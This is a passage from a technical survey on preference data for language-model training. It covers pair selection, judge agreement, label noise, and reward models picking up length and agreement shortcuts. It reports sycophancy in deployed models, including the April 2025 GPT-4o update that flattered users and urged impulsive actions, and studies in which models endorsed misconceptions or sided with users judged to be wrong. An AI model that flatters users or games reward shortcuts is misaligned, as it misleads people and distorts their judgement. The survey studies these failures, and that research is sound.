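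They also kept the chosen responses fixed and had the model write new rejected ones during training. In theory this is close to supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, because lowering the probability of responses sampled from the current model has no effect on average. On UltraFeedback, the model trained this way scored 37.6, compared with 35.8 for supervised fine-tuning on the same chosen responses.

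### Learning from two weak responses

Geng, Ivison and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They propose that a model can improve by learning the difference between two responses, even if neither is better than what the model already writes.

Their clearest demonstration uses something easy to count. Llama 3.2 3B wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per response. Geng and colleagues made responses with two or three headings and trained the model on them in different ways:

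| Training | Headings afterwards |
|---|---:|
| Supervised, on responses with 3 | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 preferred to 3 | 6.1 |

Training the model to imitate responses with three headings reduced the number of headings it wrote, as one would expect. Training it to prefer three headings to two taught it that more is better, and it added headings until nearly every word was one. The result supports the hypothesis, but it also shows that the difference between two responses can teach a model which way to change without teaching it how far to go.

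A simple mathematical case explains how this can work. Suppose a correct classifier is a vector $\theta^*$, and two imperfect teachers are vectors $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$, all of length 1. Training a student to prefer the first teacher's labels to the second's moves it, on average, in the direction $\theta_c - \theta_r$. The part of this movement that points towards the truth is

$$\langle \theta_c - \theta_r,\, \theta^* \rangle = \alpha_c - \alpha_r,$$

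where $\alpha$ is the cosine of the angle between a teacher and $\theta^*$. A teacher that is right 70% of the time has a cosine of 0.59, and one that is right 60% of the time has a cosine of 0.31. The difference is positive, so it can help a student that is already right 80% of the time. The teachers' mistakes also push the student sideways, but in a space with many dimensions these pushes seldom line up with its own mistakes. Geng and colleagues calculate that with more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such pairs of teachers would improve the student.

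Geng and colleagues then tested the idea at full scale on the same supervised Tülu 3 model that Pan and colleagues used. The original Tülu 3 recipe needed large models to write responses and about $10,000 of GPT-4o ratings. Geng and colleagues replaced both by always marking the response from Qwen 2.5 3B as chosen and the one from Qwen 2.5 1.5B as rejected, without judging individual pairs. Training on these pairs raised the model's average over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original Tülu 3 preference data. GPT-4o's choices later matched 80.5% of the labels.

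Geng and colleagues trained a model on responses from each of the 21 possible pairings of seven Qwen models. Benchmark scores rose with the average quality gap between chosen and rejected responses until the gap reached about 0.55 on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Two pairings left the model worse than before training. In both, the chosen responses came from the 72-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from the 14- or 32-billion-parameter model. The researchers suggest that when both responses are far better than the model's own, making the rejected one less likely suppresses good behaviour.

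### Whether the two findings conflict

The theories do conflict. According to one of Pan and colleagues' theorems, DPO doesn't change the probability of a response that never appears in the data. But in the heading experiment, a model trained with DPO only on responses with two or three headings learned to write 81 headings. The theorem treats every response as separate, whereas a network uses the same parameters for all of them, so training on one response changes the probability of others.

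The two papers agree more in their practical findings than in their theories. Qwen 2.5 3B averages 57.5 on the benchmarks, slightly above the model it helped to train had scored before that training, so its responses are "weak" only by the standards of earlier recipes. When the chosen responses came from the much weaker 1.5-billion-parameter model, the average rose only from 57.2 to 59.3. Both papers therefore support using chosen responses at least as good as the model's own.

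Beyond that point, Pan and colleagues kept finding gains from better responses on AlpacaEval 2, while Geng and colleagues found little further gain in their overall average. Pan and colleagues' best-over-worst pairs gave an AlpacaEval score of 36.5, and Geng and colleagues' pairs from the two small Qwen models gave 36.1. Geng and colleagues used about six times as many instructions, so the comparison isn't even, but the similar scores are hard to reconcile with the idea that the chosen responses set a ceiling on the trained model's performance.

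### AIR's advice on pairs

*AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested judgements, instructions and responses separately, again starting from the supervised Tülu 3 8B. The researchers drew responses from 17 open models and had a language model score each from 0 to 9. They then added their best choices one at a time, using 14,000 pairs throughout. The table gives the average over a group of public benchmarks.

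| Change, in the order added | Average | Gain |
|---|---:|---:|
| No preference training | 34.03 | – |
| Ordinary preference pairs | 40.37 | 6.34 |
| Judge scores each response on its own | 42.15 | 1.78 |
| Margin of 2 or 3 points | 42.60 | 0.45 |
| Chosen response scores at least 8 | 43.96 | 1.36 |
| Model's own responses mixed with others | 44.61 | 0.65 |
| Instructions with little variation in score | 45.68 | 1.07 |

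The three changes to the response pairs added 2.46 points in total, the largest share of the 5.31-point improvement over ordinary pairs. Adding the refinements in a different order might have divided the total differently, and a gain as small as 0.45 could be chance. Ordinary preference pairs had already produced a larger improvement than all the refinements combined.

The new judging prompt showed a single response and asked for a score, instead of showing two responses side by side. Adding detailed guidelines made the results worse. Scoring responses individually seems to contradict UltraFeedback's practice of rating four together, but the UltraFeedback team measured the accuracy of a reward model, while He and colleagues measured the quality of the trained policy.

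Separate tests of the response pairs showed larger differences. Pairs with a margin of 2 or 3 points beat those with a margin of 1 by 1.29 points on average, and those with margins of 4 or more by 5.42. With the margins held to the same distribution, pairs whose chosen response scored at least 8 beat those whose chosen response scored 6 or less by 9.35 points. This agrees with Pan and colleagues' results on the quality of the chosen response. But the worse results for wide margins don't fit their findings or those of Geng and colleagues, who found wide gaps slightly helpful or harmless. The margin test by He and colleagues did not hold the chosen score constant, which may explain some of the difference. The scales also differ, so a developer can't apply a threshold from one paper to another.

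For mixed sources, He and colleagues paired one response from the model under training with each of four responses from other models. This beat using only other models' responses by 1.38 points and using only the model's own by 2.56. It mattered that each source supplied both chosen and rejected responses:

| Who wrote the responses | Average on three benchmarks |
|---|---:|
| Either source can be chosen or rejected | 29.39 |
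| Own response always chosen | 23.37 |
| Other model's response always chosen | 15.88 |

If the chosen response always comes from the same source, a model can fit the labels by recognising that source instead of judging quality. The last arrangement performed worst, leaving the model's average slightly below the 16.9 it had before preference training. He and colleagues attribute this to training that steadily suppressed the model's own way of writing. Pan and colleagues used a similar arrangement without such a decline, but they sampled new rejected responses from the model as it changed, whereas the rejected responses in the last arrangement were fixed in advance.

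He and colleagues selected instructions by how similar in quality the responses to them were. They scored five models' responses to each instruction and kept the instructions whose scores had a variance of at most 1.5. Training on these instructions raised AlpacaEval 2 by 3.7 points and ArenaHard by 4.6 compared with training on higher-variance instructions. They attribute the gains to the model having to learn fine distinctions instead of obvious errors.

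### Six pairs from four responses

Suppose someone asks how to get red wine out of a wool jumper, and a judge scores four responses from 0 to 9:

- **9:** Blot the stain, rinse it in cold water and wash the jumper by hand with wool detergent. Avoid hot water, which can shrink it.
- **8:** The same steps without the warning.
- **6:** Blot the stain and rinse it in cold water.
- **3:** Soak the jumper in chlorine bleach, which would damage the wool.

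These can form six pairs.

| Pair | Margin | What it teaches |
|---|---:|---|
| 9 over 8 | 1 | A warning about hot water is useful. Another judge might find it unnecessary, so the label is unreliable. |
| 9 over 6 | 3 | A full method with a warning is better than a partial one. |
| 9 over 3 | 6 | Good advice is better than advice that ruins the jumper. A model that never suggests bleach learns little from this. |
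| 8 over 6 | 2 | The washing step is worth including. |
| 8 over 3 | 5 | Almost the same lesson as 9 over 3. |
| 6 over 3 | 3 | Do not use bleach. The chosen response is still incomplete, so the pair also favours a poor answer. |

A developer following He and colleagues' rules for pairs would keep 9 over 6 and 8 over 6. Pan and colleagues' evidence favors the first, because its chosen response is better. But if the model tends to suggest bleach, 9 over 3 may be the most valuable pair, and a fixed limit on the margin would remove it. A pair's value depends on what the model currently gets wrong, which the scores alone don't show.

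The four scores have a variance of 5.25, above the limit of 1.5 that He and colleagues set for instructions, so their rule would exclude this instruction altogether.

### When the candidates are too alike

Even an excellent reward model can only choose among the responses that were sampled. In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) trained a reward model that uses a generated checklist when it judges responses. For each of 20,000 instructions, they sampled eight responses from the model being trained, used the reward model to form preference pairs, and trained on those pairs with DPO. Compared with a similar reward model without checklists, C2 raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 6.0 points for the supervised Tülu 3 model but by only 2.7 for Qwen3-8B.

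Kawabata and Sugawara attribute the smaller gain to Qwen3's earlier training, which tends to make responses less varied and so gives a better reward model less to choose from. Checklists raised the reward model's average accuracy by 3.8 points with Qwen3 and 3.3 with Tülu 3, so a smaller improvement in the reward model doesn't explain the difference. But Kawabata and Sugawara didn't measure how varied the responses were. Qwen3 also started at 37.4, compared with 12.8 for Tülu 3, so it may just have had less room to improve.

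In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues at Meta give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If every sampled response is secular, the comparisons can't reveal this difference in values, however many people take part.

The team surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests with four responses, three of which the researchers had selected to represent different values or a balance between them. The researchers also collected responses to the same requests from 21 language models and placed both on two scales from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One scale runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from survival values (concern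 with economic and physical security) to self-expression.

People's preferences clustered around the balanced responses but spread widely in every direction. In English, all 21 models leaned towards secular and self-expression values, a range that matched only 41% of individual preferences. On average, four samples from one model included a traditional response 15% of the time and a response reflecting survival values 30% of the time. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more random, did not reliably broaden the range of values, since it can change a response's wording without changing the values it reflects.

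To fix this, the researchers asked one model to write four responses together and told it that the responses should "represent diverse values". The two figures rose to 60% and 53%. The researchers call this method negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely.

To test whether this helps training, Zhang and colleagues used instructions from PRISM and had GPT-4o choose the response closer to a given value. With responses from 21 separately sampled models, fine-tuning barely moved the policy towards that value, and its win rate over the original model stayed near 50%. With varied responses from a single model, win rates rose to about 70–90%. GPT-4o both supplied the labels and judged the results, so the experiment shows that models could learn these values from the data, not that people with those values preferred the trained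 models. The responses a model generates as traditional may also be caricatures.

The team then used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. For the first turn of each conversation, annotators chose among three deliberately varied responses and one ordinary response from Llama. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and at least ten people judged responses to each of 2,582 instructions.

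The repeated judgements help identify pairs on which people firmly disagree, which selection by score can discard. Suppose a judge gives both the religious and the secular reply to the grieving user a 9. Their margin is zero, so He and colleagues' rule would discard the pair. If users are split evenly between the two replies, their combined votes will also look the same as votes on two near-identical responses. Only a record of who chose which reply can show that people hold firm and opposite preferences.

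## Collecting the judgements

Once a developer has instructions and responses, a crowdworker, a specialist, a user of the product or another language model judges which responses are better. All of these judges make mistakes, and the pattern of the mistakes matters more than their number. Random mistakes lower a reward model's confidence in the correct ranking, but mistakes that favour a particular kind of response train the model to score that kind higher.

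### What judges record

The simplest judgement is a choice between responses. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) describes different ways of collecting it. Crowdworkers for HH-RLHF picked the more helpful response as if they had written the request themselves. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing models, vote on two responses, usually from different models. Annotators for Community Alignment chose among four responses. ChatGPT users can also give a response a thumbs-up or thumbs-down without seeing an alternative.

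Graded scales record more than which response an annotator preferred. For Llama 2, Meta's annotators also marked whether the chosen response was significantly better, better, slightly better or negligibly better. A developer can use these grades to train the reward model to separate the two responses' scores more widely when the preference is clearer. For HelpSteer, annotators rated each response separately for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. These ratings can show that one response was longer but less accurate than another, which can't be seen from a single choice.

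Written guidelines tell judges what to do when two good qualities conflict. Bai and colleagues mostly let their crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, whereas Ouyang and colleagues gave their labellers detailed instructions. Guidelines should make judges more consistent, but a mistake in them affects every label. Such a mistake is probably why the InstructGPT model wouldn't predict what a cannonball does to a pumpkin.

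Specialists can catch errors that crowdworkers miss, but they cost more and help only when the judgement depends on their expertise. A cardiologist, for example, has no advantage in judging a poem.

### How often judges agree

Three of the early projects published agreement rates:

| Project | Who made the judgements | Agreement |
|---|---|---:|
| HH-RLHF (Bai and colleagues) | Researchers and crowdworkers | about 63% |
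| InstructGPT (Ouyang and colleagues) | Labellers who produced the training data | 72.6% |
| InstructGPT (Ouyang and colleagues) | Labellers who produced none of it | 77.3% |
| Summarisation (Stiennon and colleagues) | Researchers and labellers | 77% |
| Summarisation (Stiennon and colleagues) | Researchers with one another | 73% |

Two labellers choosing at random would agree half the time, so these rates are low. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites the two lowest as evidence that preference data contains many incorrect or ambiguous labels. But the researchers who designed the summarisation task agreed with one another no more often than they agreed with their labellers, so careless labelling can't explain all the disagreement.

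An agreement rate doesn't reveal its own cause. Suppose two judges agree on 63% of pairs. They may share the same preference on every pair, but each record the wrong answer with probability $\epsilon$. They then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$(1-\epsilon)^2 + \epsilon^2 = 0.63, \qquad \epsilon \approx 0.245.$$

In that case, nearly a quarter of the labels are errors. But the agreement rate would also be 63% if nobody made any errors and people's real opinions on each pair split about 75 to 25.

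Asking the same people again can help distinguish random error from real disagreement. A judge who made a random error will often choose differently a week later, while people who really disagree will each repeat their own choice. Judges may also share a bias, such as a liking for confident prose, which raises the agreement rate. They will then repeat their choices, though many would change their minds if they had time to check the facts.

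### Random error

Suppose a share $p$ of judges truly prefer response A to response B, and each label flips with probability $\epsilon$. The share of labels that favour A is

$$p' = (1-\epsilon)\,p + \epsilon\,(1-p).$$

If 80% of annotators truly prefer A and 25% of labels flip, then $0.75 \times 0.8 + 0.25 \times 0.2 = 0.65$, so 65% of labels favour A. The log-odds, the score gap that a Bradley-Terry reward model learns, fall from $\log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$ to $\log(0.65/0.35) = 0.62$. A still scores higher, as it would at any flip rate below 50%.

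With the noise, a developer needs about 40 labels to put the share favouring A two standard errors above one half, compared with about 7 without it.

It also compresses large differences more than small ones. If every judge prefers A and 25% of labels are flipped, 75% of all labels favour A, which gives a gap of 1.10. The reward model would treat an error that every judge objects to as less than twice as bad as a blemish that four judges in five object to.

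Real judges err more often on some subjects than on others, so the scores shrink more on those subjects. For example, a tired crowdworker is more likely to misjudge a proof than a joke.

### Who does the judging

Real disagreement is different from label noise. If 20% of people prefer B after careful reflection, a label favouring B can accurately record their preference.

PRISM, the source of the exchange about South Africa's president, is unusual because it records who gave each judgement. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, including samples chosen to match the British and American populations. Participants first answered a survey about their background and what they wanted from a language model. They then held 8,011 conversations with 21 models and scored the responses. The researchers encouraged many participants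 to discuss values or controversial subjects, on which they expected disagreement.

In PRISM, different groups raised different topics, and the ranking of the models changed with the people doing the rating. InstructGPT's labels came from about 40 contractors, and a different 40 might have favoured a different model. PRISM doesn't settle whose preferences should count, but it records who gave each rating, so developers can see that they have a choice to make. Most preference datasets discard this record, and a reward model that gives each response a single score then averages over the groups. PRISM is also limited because nearly all its conversations are in English.

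### Estimating the noise in public datasets

Some researchers have tried to find wrong labels without asking the judges again. In an early attempt, Wang, Zheng and colleagues trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, shuffling the training order each time. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected response's score from the chosen response's score and called the average across the models the preference strength. It was negative for about 25% of the pairs, so on average the models scored the rejected response higher even though they had trained on the opposite label.

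They then ranked the validation pairs by strength and had GPT-4 judge them. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 95.6% of the 500 strongest pairs, 54.4% of those with a strength near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 weakest. In one near-zero pair, the user asked for help with a running routine, and the two replies were almost identical, both asking what kind the user wanted.

New reward models trained on separate slices of the data showed the same pattern. The model trained on the weakest 20% of pairs did worse than chance on the validation set, and the one trained on the next 20% did about as well as chance. Flipping the labels on the weakest 20% made them useful for training. Training on only the strongest 10% did not give the best results, apparently because such easy pairs let the model rely on superficial patterns.

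This is good evidence that reward models can find labels that don't fit the rest of a dataset, but weaker evidence that those labels are wrong. A minority with consistent but unusual preferences would also produce labels that don't fit, and flipping those labels would replace the minority's judgements with the majority's. GPT-4's agreement doesn't rule this out, because its judgements may match the majority's.

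A later set of estimates comes from Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*:

| Dataset | Annotator | Samples | Estimated noise |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 118,251 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 97,816 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 38.97% |
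| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.77% |

These figures are the share of samples flagged by Cleanlab, an open-source tool for finding label errors. Cleanlab compares each label with the prediction of a classifier that was not trained on that label, and flags the label if the classifier confidently predicts a different one. The paper gives little detail about the classifier used for these estimates.

A flagged label in HH-RLHF may be an error, a minority opinion or a case the classifier handles poorly, so the 39% figure is not the share of judgements that are wrong. The method may also mishandle comparisons. Pan, Yang and colleagues train reward models on single responses labelled good or bad, and their count of 321,600 is exactly twice the 160,800 pairs in HH-RLHF's training set. This suggests that they treated every chosen response as good and every rejected one as bad. That would label one of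 the two replies about running good and the other bad, although neither reply alone contains enough information for a classifier to predict its label.

The table fits this explanation. The three datasets with low estimates contain ratings of individual responses, and the two with high estimates contain comparisons. The difference between 6% and 39% may therefore be due more to the format than to how careful the judges were.

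A low estimate doesn't prove that the labels are good either. If every judge makes the same mistake, the classifier learns to predict it and Cleanlab doesn't flag it.

### Errors that follow a feature

Let $q(y)$ be the quality that judges would see on careful reflection, and let $f(y)$ be 1 if a response agrees with the user and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose judges are drawn to agreement, so that they choose according to

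$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big(q(y_1) - q(y_2) + b\,[f(y_1) - f(y_2)]\big),$$

where $b$ is the strength of the attraction. The reward model's loss is lowest at $r(y) = q(y) + b\,f(y)$, up to a constant. The reward model learns the bias along with the quality, and extra labels only help it to estimate $b$ more precisely.

For example, a user states something false, and response A corrects them while response B agrees. On reflection, 80% of judges would prefer A, but half of those choose B because it is more pleasant to read. Only 40% of labels therefore favour A, and the log-odds fall from 1.39 to −0.41. That makes $b$ about 1.8, and the reward model may add this bonus to agreeable responses on subjects that the data never covered. If the reference model gave both responses equal probability, the best policy with $\beta = 0.1$ would favour B by 58 to 1.

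If such pairs make up a tenth of the dataset, only 4% of all labels are wrong, compared with 25% in the random case. But here the order of the two responses has reversed.

Taking a majority vote among more judges reduces random errors but strengthens a bias the judges share, such as a preference for agreeable responses. If five judges each make random errors 25% of the time, their majority vote is wrong about 10% of the time. But if each judge has a 60% chance of choosing the agreeable response, the majority chooses it 68% of the time.

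Assertiveness has this effect too, as well as agreement. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had language models write responses that varied in assertiveness. Annotators reported fewer factual errors in the assertive ones, so a confident tone partly hid mistakes they were supposed to penalise. The paper also offers preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes models disproportionately more assertive.

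### Do judges prefer agreement?

Sycophancy is the habit of telling users what they want to hear. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found sycophancy in all five assistants tested, which came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. The assistants also praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it.

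To see whether preference data could be the cause, the team took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 describe how the two responses differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They then fitted a statistical model that predicted the human choice from these features. This model was correct on 71.3% of new pairs, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

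Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of whether a response would win, though truthfulness also helped. No single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. But with $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy would turn a 56% chance of winning into odds of 11 to 1.

Sharma and colleagues then tested judges directly on 266 common misconceptions. The reward model for Claude 2 scored a persuasive response that endorsed the misconception above a plain correction 95% of the time. This partly reflects a bias toward detail, because the plain corrections gave no explanation. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, the reward model usually scored it higher, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the false response higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also tended to prefer the explained corrections, but less reliably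 as the misconceptions got harder.

These tests were severe because the team had picked each sycophantic response as the best of 4,096 attempts, and the crowdworkers could not look anything up. The results show how a very persuasive model could mislead its judges, but they do not measure how often this happens with ordinary data. The crowdworkers chose falsehoods because they could not recognise them, not because they held the misconceptions themselves, so asking them to be less susceptible to flattery would not have helped.

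Optimising against the Claude 2 reward model did not always increase sycophancy. When researchers used it to pick the best of up to 32 responses, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured fell. Some kinds rose during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but sycophancy was already present when that stage began, so pretraining and supervised fine-tuning probably contributed too.

In a more recent study, Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta examined whether the agreement that judges reward is inappropriate, since agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophancy. They had a language model grade how far each response endorsed the user's claims and whether that endorsement was warranted. The table shows how often the preferred response was more, equally or less agreeable than the alternative.

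| Dataset | More | Equal | Less |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

The preference for agreement is modest and often appears where agreement is deserved. But the datasets differ when the user makes an invalid moral claim. In these cases, the more agreeable response in Chatbot Arena wins 23 percentage points more often than it loses. The margin is 3 points in HH-RLHF and slightly negative in Community Alignment.

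This weakens the simple explanation that people like flattery and models learn it from them. The data could still encourage flattery, because a reward model trained mostly on deserved agreement may learn that agreement is good in general. Community Alignment also comes from Meta, and two of the study's authors helped create it, so an outside replication would be valuable. The differences between datasets could come from the people, the requests or the way the question was asked.

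### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after the rollout finished. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the behaviour on too much focus on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, each with its own weight. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check".

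OpenAI has not published its weights, but an example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal lowers the reward for a flattering response by 1, while user ratings raise it by 2. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and user ratings have 20%, flattery lowers the total reward by 0.4. If the weights are 60% and 40%, flattery raises the total by 0.2, and training starts to encourage flattery. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and has not released an experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings.

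OpenAI's checks before release did not catch the problem. They included no test for sycophancy. The general behaviour tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because of the users' response. The user trial relied on the same kind of judgement as the new reward signal, so it was poorly suited to revealing a bias in that judgement. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests and committed to blocking releases over such problems even when user trials look good.

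### When the judge is the person being flattered

Unlike a crowdworker, a user who gives a thumbs-up has a personal stake in the answer. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied how this stake affects people's judgement. They first tested 11 leading models, which endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

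Some of the test cases came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers picked 2,000 posts in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* describes a post about someone who left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The top human reply explained that visitors to such a park should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

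The study then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. A preprint by Cheng and colleagues (2025) describes two of them, including one in which 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model. The model endorsed their actions in half of the conditions and didn't in the other half. Those who talked to the sycophantic model felt more certain that they had been right and were less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its responses 9% higher for quality and were more willing to use it again.

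That last result matters most for preference data. A reward model trained on these participants' ratings would learn to score responses higher for siding with the user. The experiments show that users can sincerely prefer a response that leaves them with worse judgement. They don't show that such ratings caused the sycophancy in the 11 models, and the human responses used for comparison came partly from popular Reddit comments, which may be harsher than most people's advice.

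### Judgements from language models

AI feedback is much cheaper than human feedback. The GPT-4o ratings behind Tülu 3 cost roughly $10,000, or less than four cents for each of its 271,409 pairs. If a person earns $20 an hour and spends three minutes on a comparison, that comparison costs a dollar, before any spending on recruitment or checks. A language model can also judge in many languages at any hour, and a developer who changes the guidelines can relabel the whole dataset overnight.

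Language models don't get tired, and developers can make the models' judgements almost perfectly repeatable. The judgements can also be accurate when the model is given a narrow question and worked examples. The grader that Bhattacharjee and colleagues used to identify inappropriate agreement matched the majority of three human labellers on 92% of 299 examples, after those labellers had discussed the cases they disagreed on. This is higher than any agreement rate from the early RLHF projects, but the judges in those projects had to decide which response was better overall, a much vaguer question.

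A judge model's consistency is a disadvantage when the model is wrong, because it applies the same biases to every pair. A thousand crowdworkers have different biases, some of which cancel out. Many judge models were also trained with RLHF, so a preference for agreement or confident prose that came from human labels can pass into the next model's training data. Zhang, Milli and colleagues tested 21 models and found that the responses of all of them leaned towards secular and self-expression values. If these models favour the same values when judging, using several of them would not restore the missing views.

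The judge's instructions can also introduce bias, even when they emphasise qualities that seem desirable. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched 3,602 values for ones that might lead a judge model to reward sycophancy, and selected 20, including empathy, supportiveness and social harmony. They wrote two grading rubrics for each value, one that emphasised it and one that suppressed it, and used them to train a model with 3 billion parameters. After 1,000 steps, the models trained with rubrics that emphasised the values agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often. The effect is small, given that the team had looked for the most harmful values, and values picked at random sometimes increased sycophancy and sometimes reduced it.

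Developers can combine human and AI judgements. Sharma and colleagues report that Anthropic did this when it trained the reward model for Claude 2. A developer who relies mainly on AI feedback can also have people judge a sample of the pairs. Those people need time and access to sources, because a quick human judgement may agree with the model's for the same bad reason.

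## What the reward model learns from the mix

Reward-model training gives weight to any feature that helps predict the labels, whether or not judges value it. Suppose the longer response wins in 650 of 1,000 pairs, perhaps because longer answers tend to be more complete. A rule that always favors the longer response is then right 65% of the time. Its loss is lowest when it scores the longer response $\log(0.65/0.35) = 0.62$ higher, which lowers the average loss from 0.69, the loss for equal scores, to 0.65. Length is then a shortcut, a surface feature the model uses in place of what the judges wanted.

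A reward model that can judge quality, but only imperfectly, will still use length to predict which response wins. Suppose the response it judges better wins 70% of the time, the longer response wins 65% of the time, and the errors of these two signals are independent. The best predictor then adds 0.85 to the score of the response that looks better and 0.62 to the score of the longer one. When the shorter response looks better, it scores only 0.23 higher.

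Adding 300 pairs in which the shorter response wins would make the count 650 each way, so length alone would no longer predict the winner. But these pairs have to resemble the old ones. If all 300 instructions ask for an answer in one sentence, the reward model can learn that exception and still score longer responses higher everywhere else. A better addition would be an ordinary question about ibuprofen, with a short correct answer chosen over a long one that gets the dose wrong. Pairs of equal length don't help, because the rule gives both responses the same score and its best weight stays at 0.62. Ties between a long and a short response help somewhat, and a thousand of them would lower the weight to 0.30. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) uses ties this way, selecting those that most change the model's reliance on features such as length.

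### Length in three early datasets

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) showed that a small imbalance can produce a strong shortcut. They trained 7-billion-parameter reward models on three datasets, then used each model to train a policy with PPO. WebGPT contains human comparisons of long answers to open questions, Stack contains Stack Exchange answers ranked by votes, and RLCD contains conversations in which a language model wrote both the good and the bad responses.

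| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Longer response wins | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Reward model's accuracy | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation of score with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before and after PPO | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

For the last row, they sorted responses into groups of similar length and measured how much the reward rose within each group. The 2% for WebGPT is uncertain because few responses from before and after training had similar lengths. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer, the figure was 15%.

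WebGPT's preference data favored longer responses the least, but its reward model's scores had the strongest correlation with length. Singhal and colleagues looked for the reason by tracking the gap between the two responses' scores in each training pair. Most gaps stayed near zero, so the model had learned little from those pairs and had apparently learned mostly from a small set of easy ones. Where the gap was wide, the longer response usually had the higher score, including in most of the pairs where the model scored the rejected response much higher.

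Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. The resulting policies beat the supervised model in 56%, 59% and 64% of comparisons on the three datasets, compared with 58%, 58% and 63% for policies trained with the learned reward. Language models judged these comparisons and may favour length themselves. However, choosing the longest of eight responses from the supervised model won only 48%, 57% and 52% of comparisons, even though on WebGPT and RLCD those responses were longer than the ones from the length-trained policies. Training for length therefore improved something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policies added words by writing more descriptively.

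"A Long Way to Go" tested the obvious remedy, which is to balance the data by removing pairs until longer and shorter responses win equally often at each size of length difference. On Stack, the correlation between length and reward disappeared, and the new policy beat the standard one in 57% of comparisons while writing much shorter responses. On WebGPT the correlation also disappeared, but the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, little better than guessing. On RLCD the correlation only fell from 0.67 to 0.62. One possible reason is that the preference for length can still vary by subject after the totals are balanced. If longer answers win 80% of the time on history and 20% on cookery, with equally many pairs on each, length doesn't predict the winner overall but still predicts it well within each subject.

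The data also determines whether a shortcut raises or lowers a response's score. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) found that ordinary reward models for mathematical reasoning gave clearly lower scores to longer solutions. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) found that when one model wrote every chosen response and another wrote every rejected one, a simple classifier could tell the two apart by features like bold text and heading marks. The paper attributes poor results from some model pairs to this shortcut, but it did not test that explanation by changing the formatting.

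### Correcting several shortcuts at once

Balancing by hand becomes impractical when length, tone and flattery all predict the labels. Ye and colleagues change the loss instead. (Their method is called PRISM but has no connection with the dataset of that name.) They first measure the suspected shortcuts in every response. Simple programs count length and variety of vocabulary, while GPT-4o rates qualities such as sycophancy from 0 to 10. In simplified notation, training then minimises

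$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(\Delta r - \lambda_1 K)\big] + \lambda_2 \sum_j \rho_j^2.$$

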